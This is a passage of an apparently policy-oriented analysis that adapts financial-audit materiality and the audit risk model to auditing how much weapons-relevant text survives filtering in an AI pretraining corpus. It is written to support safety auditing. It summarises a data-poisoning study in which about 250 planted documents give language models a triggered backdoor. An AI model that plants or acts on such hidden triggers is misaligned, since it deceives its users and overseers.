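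A "clearly trivial" level is hard to set for hazardous documents. A clearly trivial error has to be inconsequential in its nature as well as its size, and nobody can tell whether a hazardous document is inconsequential without reading it. Using the same percentage as for the manufacturer would set the level at 5% of 2,000, or 100 documents, but this takes only size into account. The auditor should probably list every hazardous document found, which would take little work because even a large random sample would contain few of them.

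Setting the threshold as an absolute number also assumes that the danger depends on how many hazardous documents a model is trained on, not on their share of the training data. Only experiments on models can settle whether it does.

### Separate limits and single documents

ISA 320 and AS 2105 require a lower threshold for particular items if smaller errors in them would influence users. Typical examples are executives' pay and transactions with related parties, such as a sale to a company that a director owns. Investors care about these more than the sums involved would suggest.

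Hazard classes are an obvious equivalent, because users probably don't worry equally about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear text. Suppose 41,000 of the 820,000 hazardous documents belong to the class that users fear most, and the agreed limit for that class is 50. A filter with a recall of 99.76% on every class would meet the overall threshold but leave about 100 documents in that class, twice the limit. Meeting the limit would require a recall of 99.88% on that class. Recall probably varies between classes, so a filter could meet the overall threshold by working well on common kinds of hazardous text while working poorly on a rare one.

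Separate limits therefore seem worth having, but not many. Each extra class needs its own definition and labelled examples, and testing a limit of 50 documents in a corpus of 820 million takes a far larger sample than testing a limit of 2,000.

A single document could be material by itself. Under ISA 320, the circumstances of a misstatement may make it material even if it is below the threshold. An auditor who found one document with unusually complete and dangerous information could not dismiss it just because the limit was 2,000. The developer's claim to have removed all hazardous text would be wrong in a way that any government would want to know about.

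ISA 320 and AS 2105 both accept that auditors cannot practicably design tests to catch every error that is material only because of its nature. Investors can tolerate this because a small undetected error seldom ruins them. In a corpus, however, the few documents that would be material on their own are the ones people most want the auditor to find. A clean opinion based on a threshold of 2,000 would offer little assurance about them, and the auditor should say so. How much this limitation matters depends on whether a model can learn anything useful from training once on one document among hundreds of millions.

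### Precedents outside finance

Other fields have adapted materiality, or something like it, to subjects other than money. Greenhouse-gas verification is closest to the financial model. Under the EU's emissions trading system, an independent verifier checks each plant's reported emissions. The rules set materiality at 5% of reported emissions for most plants and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The threshold is therefore 2,000 tonnes for a plant reporting 40,000 tonnes and 200,000 tonnes for one reporting 10 million.

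These rules show that a regulator can set a threshold in law for something physical and leave private verifiers to apply it. But the percentage works because one tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage as another and the operator must surrender an allowance for each tonne. Hazardous documents vary much more in the damage they could do. Large plants get a lower percentage, but their permitted error in tonnes is still far bigger. A similar rule for training data would let the developers with the largest residues of hazardous text make the largest errors.

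The European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which the European Commission adopted in 2023, use "double materiality". A company has to report on a matter if it is financially material or if it involves significant effects on people or the environment ("impact materiality"), even if those effects would not interest investors. Companies judge the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how widely it spreads and how hard it is to put right. For harms that have not happened yet, they also consider likelihood, but severity takes precedence for possible human rights abuses.

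Impact materiality fits hazardous text better than a test based on investors' decisions. Most of the people a weapon might kill will never read a statement about training data, so they are not "users" in the auditing sense. A threshold based only on users' decisions protects them only if some user, such as a government, acts on their behalf. Impact materiality counts harm to them directly. It also gives weight to unlikely but irreversible harms, such as those that downloadable weights could cause once the developer cannot recall them. But it doesn't yield a number, so two companies could apply the same criteria in good faith and come to very different conclusions.

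American regulators have been moving the other way. The Journal of Accountancy's *SEC proposes rescission of climate disclosure rules* reports that in 2026 the SEC proposed to withdraw climate disclosure rules it had adopted two years earlier, to restore a "materiality-focused" approach. The SEC means materiality to investors. A law that required "material" disclosures about training data could therefore mean different things in Brussels and Washington.

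The nearest precedent for an absolute threshold tied to a weapon is the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors, who check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plan their work around this quantity. It is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, regardless of the size of the plant or the country's stockpile. The IAEA derives the figure from the harm it is trying to prevent, and a threshold for hazardous text would ideally be set the same way.

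The IAEA's experience also shows that measurement error can exceed the threshold. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors use seals and cameras as well as weighing. The problem is larger in the running example, where the difference between a recall of 90% and one of 98% is 65,600 documents, about 33 times materiality. An auditor would similarly need evidence about how the filter operated as well as a count of the documents it missed.

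The threshold itself may also be wrong. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that the IAEA's significant quantities were far too high, but the agency kept them. Setting a threshold is harder for text than for plutonium. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a weapon needs, and quantities of it can be added together. No one has a comparable estimate for text, and a second copy of a document adds no new information.

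A threshold for hazardous text could sensibly borrow from both precedents. It would count harm to people who never read the developer's statement, as impact materiality does, and it would be a fixed amount, like a significant quantity. The 2,000 in the running example is a fixed amount, but so far no evidence about actual weapons or models supports it.

### Does a threshold license harm?

Some people will object to any threshold above zero. An immaterial accounting error costs investors little, almost by definition, but one of 2,000 surviving documents might contribute to a mass killing. On this view, no number of them is acceptable, and a published limit would make things worse by giving developers a target. A developer whose filter left 1,200 hazardous documents could loosen it until 1,900 survived, recover some useful biology text and still pass.

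Levitt's complaint about deliberate errors suggests that this worry is realistic. The SEC's staff reasoned in SAB 99 that managers who deliberately misstate earnings by slightly less than the threshold presumably believe the difference matters to investors, so an auditor should not assume that it is immaterial. An auditor of training data could likewise refuse to treat the margin as an allowance, and check whether the developer loosened its filter after learning the limit. Intent would be harder to judge than in accounting, because choosing a classifier's cutoff is always deliberate and developers have legitimate reasons to keep useful text.

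A threshold also does not entitle anyone to keep hazardous documents they know about. ISA 450 requires the auditor to ask management to correct every misstatement on the list, however small. For a corpus, this would mean removing every hazardous document the auditor finds and looking for others like it. The margin of 2,000 would then cover only documents that nobody has found. This works only if the audit takes place before training, because deleting a document afterwards does not change a model already trained on it.

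The main argument for stating a threshold is that developers already have one, whether or not they write it down. O'Brien and colleagues had to choose a cutoff for their classifier, and each option would have left a different amount of hazardous text in the corpus. The developer in the running example accepted 16,400 surviving documents, on its own estimates, when it decided to start training. Leaving the limit unstated would have kept the same documents in the corpus and made the decision harder for outsiders to see and criticise. British auditors of listed companies have to publish the materiality figure they used, partly so that readers can judge it, while American auditors do not have to disclose theirs.

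A threshold of zero would avoid appearing to approve any hazardous text, but an auditor could give a clean opinion only after checking all 820 million documents and labelling each one correctly. Some critics might welcome that result, and they would be right that a developer should stop claiming to have removed all hazardous text if it cannot show that it did. It should instead report an estimate or a maximum for the amount that remains.

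There is a fairly strong case for stating a threshold, but it does not follow that 2,000 is low enough or that an auditor should choose the number. In a financial audit, the auditor sets materiality using professional judgement, and the client pays the auditor's fee. That arrangement is tolerable when the worst outcome is that investors lose money. How much weapons-relevant text the public should accept is a political choice, and a legislature or regulator is better placed to make it than a firm the developer hired.

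## How much surviving text it takes to teach a model

The limit of 2,000 hazardous documents in the running example is invented. To defend a real limit, a regulator would need to know how a model's dangerous abilities grow as more hazardous text gets past the filter. Toxicologists call this kind of relation a dose-response curve. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for weapons-relevant text in a pretraining corpus, but several research groups have measured something similar with harmless text, images or proteins.

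### Count or share

A limit on hazardous text can be set as a number of documents or a percentage of the corpus. Two large experiments gave conflicting results about which of these determines what a model learns.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of language models to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The intended behaviour was writing gibberish, a harmless stand-in that involves no hazardous knowledge. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each model's training data.

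The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data contained 250 planted documents, but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and about a twentieth of that share, 0.00016%, for a 13-billion-parameter one, yet the effect was no weaker in the larger model. Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing model to plant a different backdoor, which switched its output from English to German. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many planted documents the model was trained on.

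Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, got the opposite result with images. They trained an image generator on about 8 million captioned pictures, 96,000 of which an automated classifier had flagged as unsafe for content such as nudity, violence and weapons. They varied the number and share of unsafe pictures, gave each model 10,000 prompts, and counted the unsafe images it produced. The unsafe content was real, but it is very different from weapons knowledge.

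| Training images | Unsafe images | Share unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Friedrich and colleagues found that 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a corpus of 8 million images and 26.2% in a corpus of 1 million. When they kept the unsafe share at 1.2% and cut the corpus to an eighth, the number of unsafe images fell from 96,000 to 12,100, but the rate of unsafe outputs hardly changed. Nearly all the unsafe outputs came from the 9,000 prompts that tried to elicit them. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data.

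Both results can be right, partly because the models learned different kinds of things. The trigger phrase never appears in ordinary text, so ordinary documents contain no other continuation for the model to learn, and adding more of them does little to weaken the learned response. An image generator's tendency to produce nudity or violence is much broader. It depends on everything in the training data that resembles the prompt, and adding safe pictures changes that mix.

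The experiments also differ in how long the models trained. In the backdoor experiment, models with a larger corpus trained for longer, and they trained on each planted document once. Friedrich and colleagues trained every model for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. A model with 8 million images therefore trained on each one about three times, while a model with 1 million trained on each about 26 times. The model with the smaller corpus trained on the 96,000 unsafe images about eight times as often.

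Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the share matters at a fixed training budget. As a check, they trained a model on 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, which suggests that extra exposure alone has little effect, though this is based on a single training run.

Hazardous knowledge probably resembles both the backdoor and the image generator in some ways. A specific technical fact is like the backdoor because millions of recipes and news stories do not contradict it, so the number of documents that state it is likely to matter more than their share of the training data. General skill in a field could behave more like the image generator, since a model of limited size has to divide its capacity among everything it learns. It is somewhat reassuring that 250 surviving hazardous documents might cover 250 subjects,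 whereas the 250 planted documents all taught one very simple lesson.

The choice makes an enormous difference in the running example. The 16,400 surviving documents are about 65 times the number that created the backdoor, but they are only 0.002% of the corpus. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to their results:

*q* = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + *p*ⁿ)

Here *q* is the percentage of unsafe outputs, *p* is the percentage of unsafe training images and *n* is 1.16. At *p* = 0.002, the residue raises *q* by less than 0.01 percentage points. This only illustrates how much the two readings differ, because it applies a formula for images to text, at a share 300 times smaller than the lowest one tested.

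If the number of surviving documents matters, a percentage threshold is a poor choice because it allows more of them as the corpus grows. Keeping the number at 2,000 also gets harder, since a developer with ten times as much text and the same prevalence would need a recall of 99.976% instead of 99.76%. *Beyond Data Filtering* similarly concludes from the backdoor result that larger models would need increasingly accurate classifiers for the same protection.

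If the share of hazardous documents matters, a fixed limit on their number is too strict for a large corpus and too lax for a small one. For example, a developer might add 8.2 million specialised documents late in training. If 2,000 of them were hazardous, the share would be 0.024%, a hundred times that in the running example. Until someone settles whether number or share matters for hazardous text, it would be cautious to limit both the absolute number in the whole corpus and the percentage in each stage of training.

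### Whether any level is safe

The image generator produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time after training on a clean corpus, in which a classifier had found no unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues considered whether the classifier had missed some, and retrained the model on only those images that four different classifiers all judged safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, but unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. They suspect that the model composes unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. The exact rate for the clean corpus is uncertain, since retraining on it with other random seeds gave averages between 14.5% and 19.3%. The corpus with 1.2% unsafe images gave between 21.6% and 22.0%, so the difference between the two corpora is fairly secure.

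Text filtering has a similar floor, which is the ability a model would have even if no hazardous text survived. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic children's stories, leaving out every story labelled with a particular topic. For one topic, the filtered model predicted stories on that topic as well as an unfiltered model did 65% of the way through training. Children's stories resemble each other closely, so this floor is probably much higher than the one for weapons text. Still, a model can learn a good deal about a subject from text that we wouldn't expect any filter to remove. A threshold should therefore limit how much ability the residue adds above the floor.

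In *No Safe Dose*, the first unsafe images had the most influence. Raising their share of the training data from 0% to 1.2% increased unsafe outputs by about 4 points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% increased them by less than 1. The title is stronger than the experiment supports, because the lowest contaminated share tested was 0.6%, and a much smaller one might have had no measurable effect.

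Experiments on text have found the same pattern. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text as a proxy for hazardous text. They flipped a random fraction of their classifier's labels, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise that to about 19%. They found that small increases in error made filtering much less effective when the error rate was low, but had a much smaller effect when it was already high.

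The corrupted labels let medical text in and also removed harmless text, so this test does not isolate the effect of missed documents. An experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* comes closer. Researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, and hid a known fraction of the Spanish text from the filter. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish samples got through.

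*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in fine-tuning, with unwanted traits in place of hazardous knowledge. A score for how far the traits leaked rose by 7.3 points when the filter missed 5% of the relevant examples, 21.4 points when it missed 25%, and 36.5 points when it missed 50%. On average, each of the first five percentage points of misses added about 1.5 points to the score, and each of the last 25 added about 0.6. Wrongly flagging harmless examples made comparatively little difference.

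If hazardous text follows the same curve, an error of 2,000 documents matters more when the reported residue is small. An extra 2,000 documents would change the model's abilities more in a corpus reported to have none than in one reported to have 16,400. A single materiality figure for both would be too loose for the developer with the cleaner corpus or too tight for the other.

None of these experiments tested the miss rates that matter most for an audit. The filter in the running example misses 2% of hazardous documents and would have to miss less than 0.25% to meet the limit. The curves are steep at the lowest miss rates tested, but no one knows whether they stay steep or flatten out below that.

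Roland and colleagues provide some evidence on real dual-use subjects. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Each subject was only about 0.25% of the data, yet leaving it out made the model measurably worse at that subject. The residue in the running example is about 20 million tokens, which is half the amount of virology text in that experiment, but its share of the training data is about 125 times smaller.

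They also tested what happens when only some of the target text is labeled, as with an imperfect filter. Filtering then removed far less of the unwanted ability than their proposed method, which confines that ability to a removable part of the model.

Filtering has a bigger effect on larger models, but this does not show that they are safer. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found this in protein models, and explain that the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones. A widening gap therefore does not mean that a large filtered model knows less than a small one,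 or that it learns less from the documents a filter missed.

Rathi and Radford conjecture that sufficiently capable models might pick up dangerous abilities from the few samples that slip through a filter. Filtering would then work better as models grow, up to a point, and worse after that. They offer no direct evidence. The backdoor experiment is slight evidence against the conjecture, since a 13-billion-parameter model needed about as many planted documents as a 600-million-parameter one. But commercial models can be far larger than either, and a threshold that ignored the conjecture would be hard to defend.

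A developer can make the filter much more aggressive. Rathi and Radford lowered their classifier's cutoff so that it removed up to half of all tokens. Even a poor classifier then removed nearly all the medical text, and larger models learned enough from what was left to recover much of their general ability. At any given size, though, models performed worse on everything else. A developer that cannot measure its filter's recall precisely could still use this approach to stay well inside a limit.

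### Whether documents count equally

A limit of 2,000 documents counts each one as equally bad. *No Safe Dose* gives some reason to doubt that they are. The table below compares how common each category was among the unsafe training images with how much it added to unsafe outputs when the unsafe share of the training images rose from 0% to 1.2%.

| Category | Share of unsafe training images | Added to unsafe outputs (points) |
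|---|---|---|
| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 0.8 |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 1.8 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 0.5 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 0.8 |
| Five other categories | 6.5% | 0.1 |

Weapons and drugs were the largest category but contributed only 0.8 of the 4.1 points. Sexual content contributed as much with about a third as many images. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that training images matter most for things a model can't learn to draw without them. The low figure for weapons doesn't imply that text about weapons is low-risk, because a picture of a weapon doesn't teach anyone how to make one.

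Maiwald and colleagues found a more extreme imbalance. They trained protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from words, with and without viral proteins in the data. The subject is dual-use, but their tests measured general skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, one viral family accounted for about 77.5% of the language-modelling performance lost to filtering.

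That figure probably overstates the family's importance, since the family was common in the test data and was also the one that unfiltered models predicted best. But broadening the filter also added relatively little. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing 4.8% of the training entries instead of 0.11% had only 1.6 times the effect, despite filtering 42 times as much. Filtering some viral families also had little effect on the model's skill with others, which supports setting separate limits for different hazard classes.

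A threshold could also give documents different weights. Suppose the class that users fear most makes up 5% of the hazardous documents in the running example, and that each of its documents teaches a model 20 times as much as any other. With 98% recall, 820 documents from this class survive along with 15,580 others. The weighted residue is

820 × 20 + 15,580 × 1 = 31,980,

and the 820 documents account for just over half of it. A filter that improved only on the other classes would look much better by count but would remove less than half of the problem.

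Nobody knows the right weights. Rathi and Radford propose deciding what to filter by using data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to an ability. These estimates could in principle also serve as weights in an audit. They also point out that a classifier may miss some highly influential text because it doesn't look like part of the subject.

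A model can need to see the same thing many times to learn it, since 250 planted documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. This is mildly reassuring about a single dangerous document among hundreds of millions. However, a backdoor is a poor guide to how models learn facts, and one document could still matter if the model already knows most of the background.

A filter tends to miss documents for a reason, such as a term missing from its blocklist, and the same gap may let through everything written on one narrow topic. Two thousand surviving documents on a single technique are probably worse than 2,000 on as many different subjects. An auditor should therefore check how similar the surviving documents are as well as how many there are.

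### A clean corpus and a safe model

Removing every harmful document from a corpus would not guarantee a safe model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, analyse an idealised filter that does this. The trained model contains no information about the removed documents, but it could still have learned any amount about the subject from permitted text, and it could learn the rest quickly later. Using the *Deep Ignorance* models, they also found that the filtered model's apparent resistance to retraining could vanish with no change to its training data. Those tests were short, with three runs per setting, but they weaken one of the main reasons for filtering a corpus.

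Further training can restore abilities that filtering has removed, so an audit opinion on a corpus is weak evidence of what a model can do once someone has modified it.

The effect of the same residue can also vary greatly with how the developer trains the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes keeping the labelled target text in the corpus but confining what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Much of what the model learns from unlabelled target text also goes into those parameters. In the Spanish experiment, 144 million tokens of Spanish escaped detection, but the finished model had learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. That is less than 1% of the effect the same text would have had after ordinary filtering. Roland and colleagues apply a similar principle, using separate modules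 that a developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else.

Glarou and Jaggi keep the filter and, every 50 training steps, add one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, filtering alone raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 compared with an unfiltered model. With the extra steps, it rose by 4.09, and general performance hardly suffered. Both models learned from the same filtered corpus, so a count of surviving documents would be the same for both.

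These methods are awkward for an auditor of training data because they all use documents that an ordinary filter would remove. A developer that used one could not truthfully claim that the hazardous documents it had found were absent from training. Its corpus could exceed any limit on surviving hazardous text even if its model were safer than that of a competitor whose corpus passed. A threshold for surviving text therefore makes sense only for developers who rely on filtering alone, and a developer using another method would need to make a claim about the model itself.

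### How to estimate a threshold

A developer could estimate a threshold by deliberately leaking known amounts of text into the training data of small models. Suppose it uses medicine as the proxy domain. It removes medical text as thoroughly as it can, then puts back measured amounts, such as 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10% of what it removed. It trains several models at each level with different random seeds, tests them on medical questions and plots the scores. If *S*(*d*) is the average score after leaking *d* documents, the threshold is the largest *d* for which

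*S*(*d*) − *S*(0) ≤ *m*,

where *m* is the largest gain in ability that users would accept. The experiment can estimate the curve, but *m* is a policy choice.

Researchers have already tried most of the parts of this design. *Beyond Data Filtering* includes a curve of this kind for Spanish, made by adding increasing amounts of Spanish to a fixed body of English. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful refinement for fine-tuning on medical advice. The researchers replaced between 1% and 99% of the correct answers with harmful ones. Each larger dose contained all the harmful answers in the smaller doses, so a difference between two doses can't come from picking worse examples for one of them by chance. The researchers also repeated some runs with a new random seed to see how much results varied by chance.

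The leaked documents should resemble those that a real filter misses. Random leaks would be easier to arrange, but they would spread evenly over a subject, while a filter's mistakes may cluster. The developer could run its filter on labelled medical text and leak the documents that the filter missed.

The experiment also has to vary the count and the share separately, as Friedrich and colleagues did. A model with 1 billion parameters might train on 20 billion tokens, or about 16.4 million documents at the average length in the running example. The developer would leak 328 documents to match the running example's residue as a share of the corpus, or 16,400 to match it as a count. The larger number is 0.1% of the small corpus, the same share as with no filtering at all. The two doses differ by a factor of 50, and testing only one would mean assuming whether count or share matters.

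The harder step is going from small models to large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 100 million parameters crosses the acceptable margin at 8,000 leaked documents and one with 1 billion crosses it at 4,000. If the threshold halves with every tenfold increase in size, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross at 1,000. If the threshold levels off, it would stay at 4,000. If Rathi and Radford's conjecture is right, it could drop abruptly at some size that nobody has tested. A limit of 2,000 would be safe if the threshold levels off but too loose in the other two cases.

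The existing experiments give little help in choosing between them, since the models are small and most of the subjects are proxies:

| Study | Material | Subject | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Text | Planted backdoors (proxy) | 13 billion |
| Roland and colleagues | Text | Dual-use science and security (real), stories (proxy) | 5 billion |
| Rathi and Radford | Text | Medicine (proxy) | 1.8 billion |
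| Glarou and Jaggi | Text | Medicine (proxy) | 1 billion |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Text | Spanish, Wikipedia biology (proxies) | 254 million |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Images | Unsafe pictures (real, but not weapons knowledge) | 3.6 billion |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins | Viral proteins (real dual-use) | 3 billion |

Small models also make poor test subjects because they can't do the tasks people worry about. The models in *Beyond Data Filtering* were too small to score meaningfully on tests like WMDP, so the researchers measured loss instead. A small change in loss could accompany a large change in what a model can help someone do, or the reverse. Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet connects their measurements to biological risk, and that making that connection was beyond the scope of their work.

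Proxy subjects add another uncertainty, because a threshold measured on medicine may not hold for weapons. Medicine is common on the web, so a model can fill gaps in its medical knowledge from thousands of related documents. Text on weapons is much rarer, which could mean that each surviving document teaches the model more, or that the model lacks the background to learn from any of them. A developer could partly check this by repeating the experiment on several harmless subjects, some common and some rare, and comparing the thresholds.

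If the thresholds differ across subjects and model sizes, a regulator that needs a number soon could take the lowest one and reduce it further for models larger than those in the experiments. It should also set a date for repeating the experiments, because a limit that suits this year's models may be too loose for next year's.

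## The audit risk model

An auditor can't read all 820 million documents in the corpus, so there will always be some risk of approving it when more than the agreed limit of 2,000 hazardous documents survive. Financial auditors use the audit risk model to work out how much checking would reduce this kind of risk to an acceptable level.

### The formula

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), from the international federation of accountants, has almost the same definition. Audit risk depends on three other risks:

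- Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it too.

An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, multiplies the risks together. In its simplest form, the model is

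audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

The auditor can assess inherent risk and control risk but can't change them, because they depend on the company. The auditor can change only detection risk, by doing more or better tests.

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. Inherent risk is 100%, and the company's controls would stop a material misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 50%. Then

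detection risk = 5% / (100% × 50%) = 10%.

The auditor's tests need a 90% chance of finding a material misstatement that got past the controls. If the controls were useless, the tests would need a 95% chance. AS 2315 splits detection risk into the risk for broad comparisons (such as this year's profit margin against last year's) and the risk for detailed tests of individual entries. If the comparisons would expose half of the remaining material misstatements, the detailed tests could have a 20% chance of missing one and still meet the 90% requirement.

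The numbers are less exact than they look. ISA 200 describes risk assessment as "a matter of professional judgment, rather than a matter capable of precise measurement", and many auditors rate each risk as low, medium or high.

### The three risks in a corpus

The developer in the running example claims to have removed all hazardous text, and the claim is materially wrong if more than 2,000 hazardous documents survive. Inherent risk is close to 100%, because the corpus held about 820,000 hazardous documents before filtering. Control risk is the chance that the filter leaves more than 2,000. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's search fails to reveal that more than 2,000 remain.

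Control risk is the probability that the filter leaves a material amount of hazardous text, not the share of hazardous documents it misses. A filter with 98% recall misses only 2% of hazardous documents, but that leaves 16,400 of them, which is more than the material amount. An auditor who trusts the recall figure should therefore put control risk at about 100%. A control risk of 50% would suit a better filter, one whose recall the auditor thinks is as likely to be above 99.76% as below it. Detection risk likewise differs from the auditor's own miss rate, because an auditor could overlook many hazardous documents and still find enough to show that the claim is false.

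Some risks affect the whole engagement. AS 1101 gives the example of a declining industry, which might tempt managers to manipulate the accounts. For a corpus, an equivalent is a developer with no reliable record of which files it trained on. Searching one part of the corpus more thoroughly would not make up for that.

### Directing the search

Inherent risk varies widely within a corpus. A scientific paper is much more likely to contain hazardous text than a recipe is. Under ISA 200, auditors should direct their effort to the areas where they most expect material misstatements.

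The table below shows how this might work for a developer with a better filter than the one in the running example. The auditor divides the limit of 2,000 surviving documents equally among four sources, so more than 500 in any source counts as material. The auditor aims for an audit risk of 5% for each source. All the figures are invented.

| Source | Documents | Hazardous before filtering | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk allowed |
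|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 20 million | 400,000 | 100% | 30% | 17% |
| Technical forums | 50 million | 200,000 | 100% | 80% | 6% |
| Recipe sites | 50 million | 100 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Other web pages | 700 million | 219,900 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

Scientific papers contain almost half of the hazardous text, but the forums need the most thorough search because the auditor trusts the filter less there. The terms in the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist came from scientific papers, and a list like that may well miss the informal wording of a forum. An auditor who went only by how common hazardous text was would put too much effort into the papers.

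A small random check of the recipe sites would take little work and is worth doing, even though their estimated inherent risk is already down to the 5% target and the formula allows the auditor to skip them. That estimate is a guess, and a web crawl can easily put a page in the wrong category.

The table also omits the combined risk across the four sources. If each source has a 5% chance of containing an undetected breach, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 18.5%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor would have to aim for about 1.3% in each source. Srivastava and Mock point out in *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* that the standard model has no proper method for combining risks across accounts and leaves this to the auditor's judgement.

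### The risk that remains after a clean result

The audit risk formula gives the share of all audits that approve a corpus that breaches the limit, not the share of approved corpora that breach it. Suppose auditors examine 200 corpora, half of which breach the limit after filtering, with a detection risk of 10%. They miss 10 of the 100 bad corpora and, if they raise no false alarms, approve all 100 good ones. The 10 mistakes are 5% of the 200 audits, as the formula predicts, but 9.1% of the 110 approvals, so a corpus with a clean opinion has a 9.1% chance of breaching the limit.

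If *p* is the chance of a breach before the auditor starts testing (inherent risk times control risk) and *d* is detection risk, the chance of a breach after a clean result is

*pd* / (*pd* + 1 − *p*).

The two measures are close when a breach is unlikely to begin with, but they separate quickly as it becomes more likely:

| Chance of a breach before testing | Audit risk by the formula | Chance of a breach after a clean result |
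|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 28.6% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 100% |

The last row is the clearest case. If the auditor knows that a corpus breaches the limit, a clean test result means only that the test missed the breach.

Leslie (1984) made this criticism of the American formula in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*. Leslie worked at the accounting firm Clarkson Gordon and favoured a formula that a Canadian study group had already adopted. It was Bayesian, meaning that it updates a starting probability using evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the starting chance of a material error was 75%. The American formula put the final risk at 2.25% and the Canadian one put it at 8.3%. To reduce the final risk to 3%, an auditor using the Canadian formula would need a sample 2.2 times as large.

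The formula can even rank two audits in the wrong order. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, notes that audit risk under the formula and the chance of a breach after a clean result are not necessarily correlated. For example, if an auditor starts with a 95% chance of a breach and has a detection risk of 5%, the audit risk is 4.75%, slightly lower than the 5% in the example of 200 corpora. But the chance of a breach after a clean result is 49%, compared with 9.1% in that example.

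Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, agreed that the American formula can understate the risk, and pointed out two gaps in Leslie's alternative. One is that Leslie's formula leaves out cases where a company's own controls catch the errors, so it would give 100% for the worked example, in which inherent risk is 100%. A fuller version counts these cases as sound accounts and gives 9.1%. This is the right treatment for a filter, because the documents it removes are no longer in the training data.

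The other gap is that the model omits false alarms. If auditors wrongly reject some good corpora, mistaken approvals make up a larger share of all approvals. In Kinney's example, false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% on two tests raised the final risk only from 0.99% to 1.16%, and ISA 200 calls the risk of wrongly rejecting accounts "ordinarily insignificant". False alarms could be more serious for hazardous text. A labeller who wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000 would flag about 82,000 across the corpus, 41 times the limit. If false alarms led auditors to reject half of the good corpora in the example of 200, the share of mistaken approvals would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%.

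These calculations also assume that every corpus is either clean or clearly in breach. Leslie considered an error equally likely to be just above or just below the threshold, and found that a clean sample left the risk at almost 50%. An auditor would find it just as hard to tell 1,990 surviving documents from 2,010. Kinney doubted that allowing for such cases would change sample sizes much, and thought that auditors' imprecise judgements probably mattered more. A residue of 2,010 is also far less worrying than one of 16,400, so it seems reasonable to plan the search around large breaches, provided the auditor admits that the search could miss a small one.

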